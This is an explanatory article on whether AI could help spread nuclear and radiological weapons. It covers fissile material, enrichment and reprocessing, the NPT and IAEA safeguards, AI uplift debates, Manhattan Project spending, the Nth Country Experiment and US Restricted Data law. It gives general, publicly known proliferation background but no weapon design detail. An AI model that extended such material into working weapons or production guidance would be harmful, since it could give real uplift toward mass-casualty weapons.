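# AI and the spread of nuclear and radiological weapons

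## What a nuclear weapon requires and how its spread is controlled

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the materials and skills for making them, to states or groups that do not have them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. A treaty, international inspections, export controls and intelligence work have helped keep the number that low. All four depend on the essential materials being hard to make and hide.

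Artificial intelligence (AI) could help or hinder the spread of nuclear weapons. A model that answers technical questions might supply some of the expertise that a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. Software that sorts satellite images, trade records or sensor readings might expose a programme sooner. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) describe an arms race between technologies that enable proliferation and technologies that detect it. Similar possibilities arise for radiological weapons, or dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

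### Fissile material

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a suitable nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Under the right conditions, this becomes a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101* explains that a reactor releases the energy slowly to make electricity, while a bomb releases it all at once. Thermonuclear weapons add a fusion stage, but today's designs still need a fission explosion to ignite it.

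That requirement is fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Few substances qualify. Uranium comes in several isotopes, forms of the element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Neutrons of any speed can split uranium-235, but only fast ones can split uranium-238. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and 99.3 per cent uranium-238, according to the *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear activities. Mined uranium is therefore useless as a bomb material until someone raises its share of uranium-235.

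Raising that share is called enrichment. The two isotopes are the same element, so ordinary chemistry does not separate them, and an enrichment plant has to use the slight difference in their masses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* lists the cost, difficulty and slowness of this work among the central barriers to building a bomb. Low-enriched uranium has less than 20 per cent uranium-235. Between 5 and 20 per cent, it is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), a fuel for some newer reactors. Uranium with 20 per cent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons programmes usually seek about 90 per cent.

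A weapon can also use plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces and so cannot be mined. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The plutonium remains in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and extracting it is called reprocessing. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, separating them is easier in principle than enriching uranium, but it requires heavily shielded buildings and remote-handling equipment.

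In practice, weapons programmes use HEU or plutonium. Other materials could work in theory. The IAEA also applies safeguards to uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium, and monitors separated neptunium and americium. These materials also come from reactors, so using them would still require industrial plant.

The IAEA counts such material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount for which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

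These figures are for accounting, not weapon design. They include an allowance for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses. Writers often treat them as the amount in one bomb, or the minimum for one, and *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) corrects both readings. The IAEA uses the figures to plan inspections, which have to be frequent enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. Halving the plutonium figure would mean roughly twice as many inspections from an agency that is chronically short of money, so any change is a political matter among its member states. The United States Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, already uses a lower figure for plutonium. If a state holds ten significant quantities, inspectors must account for that stock, but ten is not an estimate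 of how many weapons the state could build.

### The stages of a weapons programme

Besides obtaining fissile material, a weapons programme must design the weapon, manufacture and assemble its nuclear and non-nuclear parts, test the result in some way, and fit the weapon to an aircraft, missile or other means of delivery. These steps don't have to follow a strict order. Design work can start long before any fissile material exists, and testing can range from computer calculations and trials of single components to a full nuclear explosion.

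Some stages of building a nuclear weapon are much easier to detect than others. Enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable emissions. Allison and Herzog point out that weaponisation, the last steps towards a deliverable weapon, can take place in small laboratories or scattered workshops. Monitoring has therefore long concentrated on the production of fissile material. AI help with design is a concern because it would come at a stage that is hard for outsiders to detect. But a design cannot become a weapon without fissile material, and a programme that had AI help with making the material would still have to build and conceal a plant.

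### A state's weapon, an improvised device and a dirty bomb

A state's armed forces must store a nuclear weapon safely, deliver it and rely on it to work. This is why states put so much effort into engineering after they have obtained the fissile material.

An improvised nuclear device is a crude nuclear explosive built by a non-state group. It might be unreliable and awkward to move, and its builders might accept those flaws. Like any nuclear explosive, it would still need highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. A group without an enrichment plant or a reactor would in practice have to steal or buy that material.

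A dirty bomb, or radiological dispersal device, spreads radioactive material without a chain reaction or nuclear blast. The harm comes from contamination, fear and the cost of cleaning up. Many radioactive materials that cannot sustain a chain reaction are used in hospitals and industry, and they are far more widespread than fissile material. The obstacles to building a nuclear weapon therefore do little to prevent dirty bombs, and the ease of imagining a dirty bomb is not evidence that someone could build a nuclear weapon.

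### The treaty and the nuclear-armed states

The main legal barrier to proliferation is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five parties that meet this definition are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any other state acquire them. All other parties agree not to make or receive nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

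In return, the treaty protects every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The right to peaceful use creates a lasting difficulty because much of the technology is dual-use. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel could also make weapons material, so a state can legally acquire much of what a weapons programme needs.

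Four more states have nuclear weapons outside this framework. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Israel does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year before, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

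The treaty is under strain. Its parties hold periodic review conferences, and the one that closed on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called this a blow to the treaty's central bargain, in which other states forgo nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of Iran's parliament debated leaving the treaty in November. Ten days later the head of the parliament's national security committee said that parliament would quickly pass an exit law once the country's leadership decided on one, according to *Fars* (2026), a report in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

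### What safeguards are for

Safeguards are the inspections, accounting and monitoring that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They are meant to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to respond, and to deter diversion by making early detection likely, but they do not physically prevent it. The IAEA concedes that nobody can really quantify the deterrent effect, but expects it to grow with the agency's ability to detect diversion.

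Safeguards are designed to cover some states less fully than others. The five nuclear-weapon states accept them only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. In India, Israel and Pakistan, safeguards apply only to particular materials, facilities and other items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Even where safeguards coverage was complete on paper, inspectors long looked mainly at what a state had declared. The discovery in 1991 of Iraq's large secret programme, which safeguards had mostly missed, showed how much that left out. The IAEA's response included the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in states that agree to it. Since then the agency has had to judge whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct, which means searching for things nobody has reported.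 Much of the hope for AI in this field is that it will help with that search.

### The two kinds of AI

Two kinds of AI matter here. Developers train predictive machine learning models on labelled or historical data to classify, forecast or flag anomalies, such as an unusual shipment among thousands. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, explain documents and write code. A language model works as an agent when it can also use software tools and carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

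Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, stress that the two kinds of model suit different users. Their study, funded by the United States Defense Threat Reduction Agency, drew on a year of surveys, interviews and a workshop with weapons specialists, so its findings are expert judgement, not experimental results. Predictive models need large amounts of relevant, curated data, often proprietary or secret, which favours governments and big organisations. Anyone can use a public language model for little or no money, but they add that a user without expertise may not notice when it is wrong. Language models have improved a great deal since the study, which weakens this objection more than the point about scarce data.

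Predictive models and language models can each serve attack or defence. A state could train a predictive model to run its own fuel plants more efficiently, and an inspector can use a language model to read foreign-language trade documents. Still, most of the worry is that language models could substitute for expertise, while most of the hope is that AI could help sort data. Allison and Herzog argue that commercial demand adds to the worry. Companies push general models to master mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for that, and some of the resulting skill unintentionally carries over to weapons work.

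Allison and Herzog turn the argument into a simple formula. A proliferator's relative advantage at time t is P(t) − D(t), where P(t) is its ability to evade detection and D(t) is the ability of others to detect it. They start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives −30, in line with the common view that detection is ahead today. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and slower later, while D rises in occasional steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. Allison and Herzog offer this as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, and it should not be treated as one, because the units are abstract and the outcome depends on assumed growth rates. The claim worth testing is that detection agencies will adopt new tools more slowly than the people they are watching for.

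### Uplift, and who might receive it

Uplift is the usual term for the ability an actor gains from AI beyond what other available sources already provide. A model that accurately summarises a published history of the Manhattan Project gives almost no uplift to someone who can get that history from a library. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for help to novices and "raising the ceiling" for when AI improves an already skilled programme, but the comparison with other sources applies to both.

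Measuring uplift takes controlled tests, and firm results are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. That is weaker evidence than observed uplift, and it does not automatically apply to nuclear weapons, where obtaining the material is so much of the problem.

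Uplift also depends on who receives it. A state with a nuclear industry already has trained staff and operating plants, and may enrich its own uranium. Its main constraints are political choice and the risk of discovery. The experts Bajema and Zarka consulted expected technically strong states to gain the most from AI, because these states can build custom models on data nobody else has.

A state starting from little has far more to learn, so a good public model might add more to its knowledge. It would still have to build the plants, import equipment and train a workforce, and outsiders could notice each of those steps. A non-state group cannot realistically produce fissile material, so advice on enrichment would be of little use to it. It would have to steal or buy fissile material for an improvised device, or use radioactive material for a dirty bomb.

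For all of these actors, intent matters as well as ability. Bajema and Zarka complain that much writing on AI and weapons ignores intent, and note that the will and the means to use weapons of mass destruction have rarely coincided, partly because conventional weapons are easier to get and control. Allison and Herzog give more weight to technical ability, arguing that states that once found the task too complex may come to see a bomb as feasible. Both views can be right, because governments have different reasons for not building a bomb. A government that renounced nuclear weapons for the sake of its alliances has little reason to reconsider just because the engineering got easier, but one that held back only because the work looked too hard might.

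## Fissile material as the main barrier

Specialists who doubt that AI will spread nuclear weapons mostly give the same reason: software cannot make highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Ian Stewart, who runs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told a webinar that AI cannot "magic up" fissile material and will not help states develop nuclear weapons they could not otherwise build, according to Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Bajema and Zarka likewise conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme. Written out, the argument runs like this:

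Premise 1: No nuclear weapon can exist without fissile material.

Premise 2: Making fissile material takes plant that is large, costly and detectable.

Premise 3: AI supplies information, not plant.

Conclusion: AI changes little about who can acquire nuclear weapons.

Premise 1 is close to a matter of physics. Allison and Herzog raise the possibility that AI could help develop pure-fusion warheads, which would not need a fission explosion to ignite them. But they have established nuclear powers in mind, and nobody is known to have built such a weapon. A more practical difficulty is that premise 2 is irrelevant to weapon-builders who don't have to make fissile material. Some states, such as Iran, already hold it, and a group might steal or buy it.

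Premise 3 describes what AI contributes as "information". That was fair when the usual example was a chatbot, but the word is too narrow for software that schedules a factory's work, monitors its machines or steers a robot. The premise still holds, because such software is of no use without a factory.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that AI cannot remove the need for a plant. The conclusion that AI "changes little" also depends on an unstated premise, that missing knowledge is only a small part of what stops people from building and running plants. Most of the disagreement is about that premise, and the best-known evidence for it comes from the 1940s.

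### What the Manhattan Project paid for

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks this spending down by site, and the shares below are calculated from its figures.

| Site or item | Millions of dollars at the time | Share of total |
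|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188.4 | 62.9% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | 390.1 | 20.6% |
| Special operating materials (mostly uranium) | 103.4 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74.1 | 3.9% |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | 1.4% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for 83.5 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending. The project spent about 21 dollars at these two production sites for every dollar it spent at Los Alamos. The workforce was just as concentrated at the production sites. A chart on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data (2013), shows at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos and its associated sites.

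*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) also separates the cost of plant from the cost of operations. Nearly three-quarters of all spending went on plant, which probably means construction and other one-off purchases. Wellerstein concludes that building the bomb was arguably more industrial production than scientific research, and quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

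This is good evidence for premise 2, but it is easy to overstate. The accounts show what the project spent money on, not necessarily what would hold back another programme. Expertise can be scarce without being expensive, and the salaries of a few thousand people at Los Alamos were bound to be small compared with the cost of the largest factories in the country. Technology has also changed. Gas centrifuges have replaced the enrichment methods used at Oak Ridge and need far less space and electricity, so a modern programme would not cost the same, and its spending might be divided differently.

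Some of the plant costs in the table, including part of the Oak Ridge bill, also resulted from technical uncertainty. In 1942 nobody could be sure which enrichment method would work on an industrial scale, so the project built plants for three of them, along with Hanford for plutonium. It also built heavy water plants in case graphite turned out to be unsuitable for Hanford's reactors.

The average cost per bomb is also misleading. Brookings divides the $20 billion spent by August 1945, in 1996 dollars, by the four devices produced, which gives $5 billion each. But most of the money went into a production system that could keep running, so material for the next bomb cost much less. AI might therefore be worth different amounts to a state that already has such a system and one that would have to build it.

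### A state with an adviser but no plant

Suppose a state with no enrichment plant or reactor had a technical adviser who had read everything, including the secret files, and never gave a wrong answer. To make its own fissile material, the state would still have to pay for production facilities, as the Manhattan Project did.

A narrow count assumes the adviser replaces only Los Alamos and the separate research budget, which together came to 7.6 per cent of spending. A more generous count also includes two of the three enrichment plants and the heavy water works, which a well-informed government might have skipped, saving another 27.5 per cent. That brings the total saving to about 35 per cent and leaves 65 per cent of the cost.

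The generous count is only a rough illustration. The enrichment plants in fact worked in combination, and doing without two of them would have caused a delay that the wartime government did not want. On the other hand, the count leaves out the mistakes that a perfect adviser would have prevented in the remaining plants. Still, on either count, most of the money went to buildings, machinery, electricity, uranium and labour.

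The state would also still face obstacles that don't appear in any accounts from 1945. It would have to find suppliers willing to sell equipment that governments now control. It would have to operate the plant long enough to accumulate material, while other governments looked for the plant and perhaps prepared sanctions or air strikes. Good advice might shorten that period but would not eliminate it.

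So the adviser doesn't turn a state without industry into a nuclear power. But saving a third, or avoiding the time lost by pursuing the wrong method, might matter to a government already close to deciding that it could afford a programme. The standard argument is strong on whether a plant is necessary but weaker on how much effort the plant takes.

### A group with material but no adviser

Suppose a group has obtained enough fissile material for a weapon but has no expert help. It would not need the equivalent of Oak Ridge, Hanford, the raw materials or the heavy water plants, which together accounted for 90.4 per cent of the spending in the table. It would also avoid the years of construction and most of the activity that inspectors and intelligence agencies watch for.

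A group that obtained fissile material would still have to design and build the device. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2025) considers it possible that a non-state group could build a crude one using public information. It says specialists therefore generally regard access to material as the main bottleneck for such a group.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has come to a similar view. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports on workshops held with the Vienna centre in 2025, and names access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. It suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may therefore deserve more attention than AI capabilities. This suits companies that sell AI models, although the workshops included nuclear security experts. The workshops excluded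 weapons development from the start because assessing it would have required classified information. The conclusion about the bottleneck is an informed judgement, and the workshops did not test how much a model could help a group that already had material.

A state without a plant to produce fissile material can do little with even perfect advice until it builds one. AI advice would be worth most to people who already have the material, because they still lack knowledge and skill, and advice can supply the knowledge. That situation has been very rare, and guarding material is the way to keep it rare. But the scarcity of fissile material is not by itself a reason to let models answer every question about weapons.

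### Enrichment

Most modern enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed so that the slightly heavier isotope drifts outwards. One centrifuge separates only a little, so a plant connects many of them in groups called cascades and runs them for years. The principle is widely published, but it is hard to make a large number of delicate machines to the same high standard and keep them working. Export controls also cover many of the parts, materials and machine tools.

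The civil industry gives some idea of the effort needed to enrich uranium. Urenco, a European company that has enriched uranium for decades, has put about $5 billion into its plant in New Mexico, according to Power Magazine. In June 2026 it announced another American plant, with construction due to start in 2029, production in 2032 and full operation in 2036.

Extending a working site is much quicker. Urenco began adding eight cascades in New Mexico in 2025 and expects to finish by early 2027. Urenco says the first five came into service ahead of schedule and on budget, as reported in World Nuclear News' *More new capacity online at US uranium enrichment plant*. Some expansions take longer. At Almelo in the Netherlands, Urenco approved a second new production line in 2025 and expects it to operate in 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity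 expansion plans* (2026).

Centrus, the only American-owned company now enriching uranium, is further behind and has to build up its manufacturing first. It started making centrifuges for its expansion in December 2025 and expects the first new capacity in 2029, as World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note* reports. The company is investing more than $560 million in the centrifuge factory alone and expects it to create nearly 430 jobs, according to World Nuclear News' *Oak Ridge at heart of US enrichment supply chain developments*. A separate $900 million government order will pay for more HALEU production, according to Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus’s HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026).

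A weapons programme would need less than these figures imply. Commercial plants supply fleets of power stations, and their owners have to obtain licences and make a profit. A government that wanted only a few weapons could use a far smaller plant and ignore the licensing, but it could not buy equipment on the open market as Urenco and Centrus do. It is more useful to compare starting a plant with extending one, because extending one is so much easier.

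AI could help with several kinds of work at an enrichment plant. Predictive models can recognise signs that a machine is about to fail, simulation can let engineers compare options before they build anything, and image analysis can help to catch faulty parts. Allison and Herzog think that language models may also guide decisions about plant design. In Bajema and Zarka's survey, where between 20 and 42 specialists answered each nuclear question, respondents saw potential for AI to optimise and troubleshoot enrichment, but thought that scarce data and the complexity of the process would limit that potential.

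The most relevant published civil example is from Centrus, which announced a partnership in March 2026 with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, to use AI software in its expansion. *Centrus and Palantir partner on US uranium enrichment* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the work had already identified nearly $300 million in "potential cost savings and efficiencies" since late January. Pulse 2.0's *Centrus Energy* lists the tasks as project controls, engineering, manufacturing, supply chain management and regulatory compliance.

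The potential savings are large, although the whole expansion costs several billion dollars. But they are only the companies' own estimate after less than two months of work, and they may not materialise. Most of the listed tasks would be familiar to any manufacturer with a big construction project. Better project management could help a state's programme as well as a company's, though it would not give anyone a new method of separating isotopes. The software for it is hard to restrict because so many ordinary businesses use it.

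The software connects systems that Centrus already runs and a newcomer lacks, including classified ones. Predictive models in particular need records of machines working and failing, which a state that has never operated a centrifuge plant does not have. Unless it can steal or buy them, it has to build a plant before this kind of AI is much use.

This helps to explain an apparent contradiction in Bajema and Zarka's study. Their experts expected technically strong states to gain the most from AI, yet the study also suggests that the effect may be greater for countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons than for established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs and processes. The state with the most to gain would then be one with a competent civil fuel industry and no weapons, because it has both the data and room to improve.

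### Reprocessing

The basic chemistry of reprocessing is old, and much of the difficulty comes from working behind heavy shielding. Repairs that would be routine in an ordinary chemical plant have to be done with remotely operated tools, and a badly designed reprocessing plant may be almost impossible to fix once it has started up.

The best-known commercial reprocessing site is La Hague in Normandy, operated by the French nuclear fuel company Orano. Its present plants came into service in stages from 1986 to 2002, according to the French nuclear safety regulator, ASNR. Operation is planned beyond 2040, and ASNR wants more done to identify replacement parts for safety-critical equipment as the existing technology becomes obsolete. A weapons programme would need a far smaller plant, with fewer parts to replace. But a secret programme would have to make those parts or risk exposure by buying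 them, whereas Orano can order them openly.

AI might ease some of this work. Orano's (2023) catalogue of digital tools for its plants includes smart sensors, AI data analysis, robots, and digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a real installation. According to an undated Orano summary, one project at La Hague combined past temperatures in the fuel storage pools with climate data to predict when the pools might become too warm, so that staff could adjust the process in time. Orano lists the study as complete.

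Orano (2025) and the technology company Capgemini announced in November 2025 that they had deployed Hoxo, a humanoid robot with onboard AI and sensors. They described it as the first intelligent humanoid robot in the nuclear sector. It works at the training school attached to Melox, a plant that makes reactor fuel containing plutonium, and not on the production line. In the same week, Equans (2025), a French engineering services company, announced a five-year contract that includes predictive maintenance at an Orano factory in Cherbourg, which makes packaging for nuclear material and does no reprocessing.

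None of these projects applies AI to the extraction of plutonium itself. That is only weak evidence that no such work exists, because an operator has commercial and security reasons to say little about its central process. The published benefits so far are in forecasting, maintenance and robot trials.

Robots deserve the most attention of the three. Reprocessing is difficult in large part because it requires remote handling, and a general-purpose robot that could do skilled repairs behind shielding would take over physical work as well as give advice. It would be the clearest exception to premise 3. A robot at a training school is far from being able to do this, and even a very good one would need a shielded building to work in and used reactor fuel to work on.

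### 3D printing and the shrinking plant

The strongest case against the standard argument accepts that plants remain necessary. AI would still help a proliferator, and weaken premise 2, if it made the plant smaller or less conspicuous. A 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, published before most of the current discussion, warned that using AI in the production of nuclear material could assist covert weapons development.

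Much of the concern is about 3D printing, also called additive manufacturing, in which a machine builds a part layer by layer from a digital file. Export controls require suppliers to get a licence before they export parts, materials and tools that governments list as sensitive. A state that printed a controlled part at home would not need to import it, so customs officers would have nothing to intercept. Allison and Herzog argue that AI and 3D printing together might let states make parts for fissile material production, undermining trade controls and reducing the need for conspicuous factories.

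Bajema and Zarka's study offers support to both sides. The specialists they surveyed expected 3D printing and robotics to help incrementally with non-nuclear components and some weapon parts, but doubted they would help with the most specialised items. In their analysis of trends, however, Bajema and Zarka write that AI combined with these technologies could shorten timelines, reduce the production footprint and help a programme avoid detection. Some of the difference may arise because the survey covered individual steps, while the analysis considered how several technologies might develop together. Neither drew on an actual case of a weapons programme using the technologies in these ways.

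The history of enrichment gives the objection some force even without AI. Centrifuge plants are smaller than the gaseous diffusion plants that preceded them, and companies are also working on laser enrichment, which non-proliferation specialists have long feared would be even easier to hide. Detection would have been getting harder for decades if it relied only on spotting enormous buildings. Outsiders have not always discovered large plants promptly, either. Allison and Herzog list Iraq's pre-1991 programme and the Iranian facilities revealed in 2002 among the clandestine efforts that outsiders eventually uncovered, but such a list cannot include programmes that nobody found.

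Allison and Herzog themselves accept that limits on materials and throughput, the amount a plant can process in a given time, would constrain a programme even if it had superintelligent help with design. A smaller plant with similar machines produces less, and it still needs uranium, which somebody has to mine or import. A state that prints parts instead of buying them still has to obtain a suitable printer, the right feedstock and equipment for checking the results. A cascade needs a great many reliable parts, and a part with the correct shape may still fail under stress.

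This reply is a good answer to the fear that AI will let many countries build arsenals quickly. It is less reassuring about a government that wants only a handful of weapons and can accept a small, slow plant. Allison and Herzog's own model caps proliferators' abilities to represent these physical limits, but the cap is still more than twice the score they give to detection today. The limits restrict how much material a hidden plant can make each year, but they do not guarantee that anyone will find the plant.

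## Design information: what is public, what is secret and what a model may recombine

A government that holds fissile material, or a group that has stolen some, still needs a weapon design. The basic physics of fission has been public since 1939, and the United States has declassified a great deal of nuclear information since 1945 but still keeps the details of weapon design secret. A language model trained on public text would matter here if that text contains enough for a workable design, or if a capable reader could work out the missing parts. The United States government used young physicists to test this in the 1960s.

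### The Nth Country Experiment

By the start of 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about how many more countries would follow, which they called the Nth country problem. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California began a secret test of whether a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons, could produce a credible design from public sources alone. The fullest account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

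Livermore began the experiment with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They were new to weapons work, but James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the experiment's summary report, placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When someone at a later briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested the answer was no.

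The rules called for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, and a small number of them had to be enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations. The physicists could use only open literature and had to avoid any contact with classified information, though they had the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. Frank explained that a raised eyebrow was a well-known way of leaking a secret, since it could reveal whether a guess was right.

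The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year, but it took about three, with roughly three person-years of work. Much of that work was reading. Selden later described going to the library, looking up one subject after another and stumbling across useful publications. Dobson said this kind of information greatly reduced the preliminary experiments they would have needed. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in 1966, and put it through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They might have finished sooner if they had not chosen a harder type of weapon than they needed to, partly because the problem appealed to them. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

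Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials at the CIA, the State Department and other agencies. They learned whether the design could work only after their final briefing at Livermore. According to Dobson, Frank told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

Others have questioned that verdict. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Eby and Germain added a critique to the summary report. Livermore's own calculations, which used computer codes the three physicists did not have, disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought the physicists were too confident in the expected yield. Wellerstein noted in 2012 that nothing in the summary report implied that anyone except the young physicists expected the design to work as planned.

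A second Livermore report, released more recently, counts against Wellerstein's reading. According to the National Security Archive, Frank writes in it that it was no secret that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded. The two verdicts could both be right, because a design can fall well short of its designers' prediction and still produce a bomb. Outsiders cannot check either verdict, because when the Department of Energy partly released the summary report in 1995, after a request by the Archive, it removed most of the technical content and the main conclusions.

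Even if the favourable verdict is correct, the experiment produced only a credible design on paper. It assumed that the imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and a supply of plutonium. An appendix to the report gives a typical cost of $60 million for the plutonium facilities, plus about $10 million a year to run them, and lists plutonium production as the major expense. The facilities would need several hundred staff, while the design took three people. The experiment therefore supports the argument that fissile material is the main barrier, while also showing that secrecy about design was a weaker barrier than many people assumed.

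The three physicists spent much of their time finding scattered publications, comparing them and doing calculations, which language models are good at. But capable people managed that work without AI, so AI would mostly save time for a state that can hire such people. A group that cannot hire them might gain more, but no document could give it the practical skill needed to build a weapon.

### John Aristotle Phillips

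The other case that writers often cite is weaker. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, set out to design an atomic bomb from public sources for a student project. He wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium more strictly. Fast Company's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* recounts that the physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise on condition that he would provide no classified information. Phillips used textbooks, declassified reports and enquiries to companies. Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation.

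Dyson's A does not establish that the design would have worked, since it is not an assessment by a weapons laboratory. The part of the paper that alarmed him described how Phillips had found the information. He said that the speed and ease of it "gave me the shivers". The case is therefore better evidence about collecting information than about designing weapons. Fast Company argues that language models can now do the same kind of collecting faster and on a larger scale, without any judgement about whether they should put all the pieces together. That describes the worry fairly, but it leaves open how much of the necessary information was in public sources to begin with.

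### Restricted Data

The government made Phillips's paper secret although he had never worked for it and had no access to its files. It could do so under an unusual American law, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. Both versions define a category called Restricted Data. In the 1954 version, it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (which includes enriched uranium and plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The 1946 definition was almost the same but did not mention design.

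Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas other American information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified". *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) explains that a new discovery might matter so much to national security that the country could not risk waiting for someone to classify it. An early draft of the 1946 act would have restricted technical information but left the related basic science free. Congress adopted a broader definition because nobody could find a reliable line between the two.

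The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who produced the information. A private person may lawfully create Restricted Data, but may not pass it to anyone who lacks authorisation. Someone without a security clearance could even create it and then have no right to keep it. The criminal penalties apply only to people who communicate or receive the data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it for that purpose.

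For most of the history of Restricted Data, the government asked private creators of such information to withhold it or stop their work. In 1950 *Scientific American* agreed to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on gas centrifuges at the government's request. Under rules the Department of Energy issued in 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy could classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and had to do so personally and in writing. The first such decision came in June 2001 and concerned a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

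Under the act, private information that fits the definition is already secret, but the 1998 rules required a signature from one of two people. Until one of them signed, the information's author could hardly have been sure whether it was legally secret.

### How information leaves the category

The 1946 act let the government declassify Restricted Data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security. In 1954 Congress wanted a civil nuclear industry, and companies needed information to build reactors, so Congress changed the test to whether publication carried "undue risk", which gives officials more room for judgement. It also told officials to keep the whole category under continuous review. Much of today's public nuclear literature exists because of the new test.

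Some information moves from Restricted Data to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. It mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, and the Departments of Energy and Defense control it jointly. For decades, this information could not return to the stricter category. FAS's *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* describes 2012 legislation to allow this, which followed Energy Secretary Steven Chu's statement to Congress that some of the information contained sensitive design details.

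Restricted Data that someone publishes without permission is still Restricted Data in law, even if anybody can download it. Under the 1998 rules, officials could also classify new information in a subject they had already declassified, provided that information had not spread widely. So whether a search engine can find something does not determine whether it is classified.

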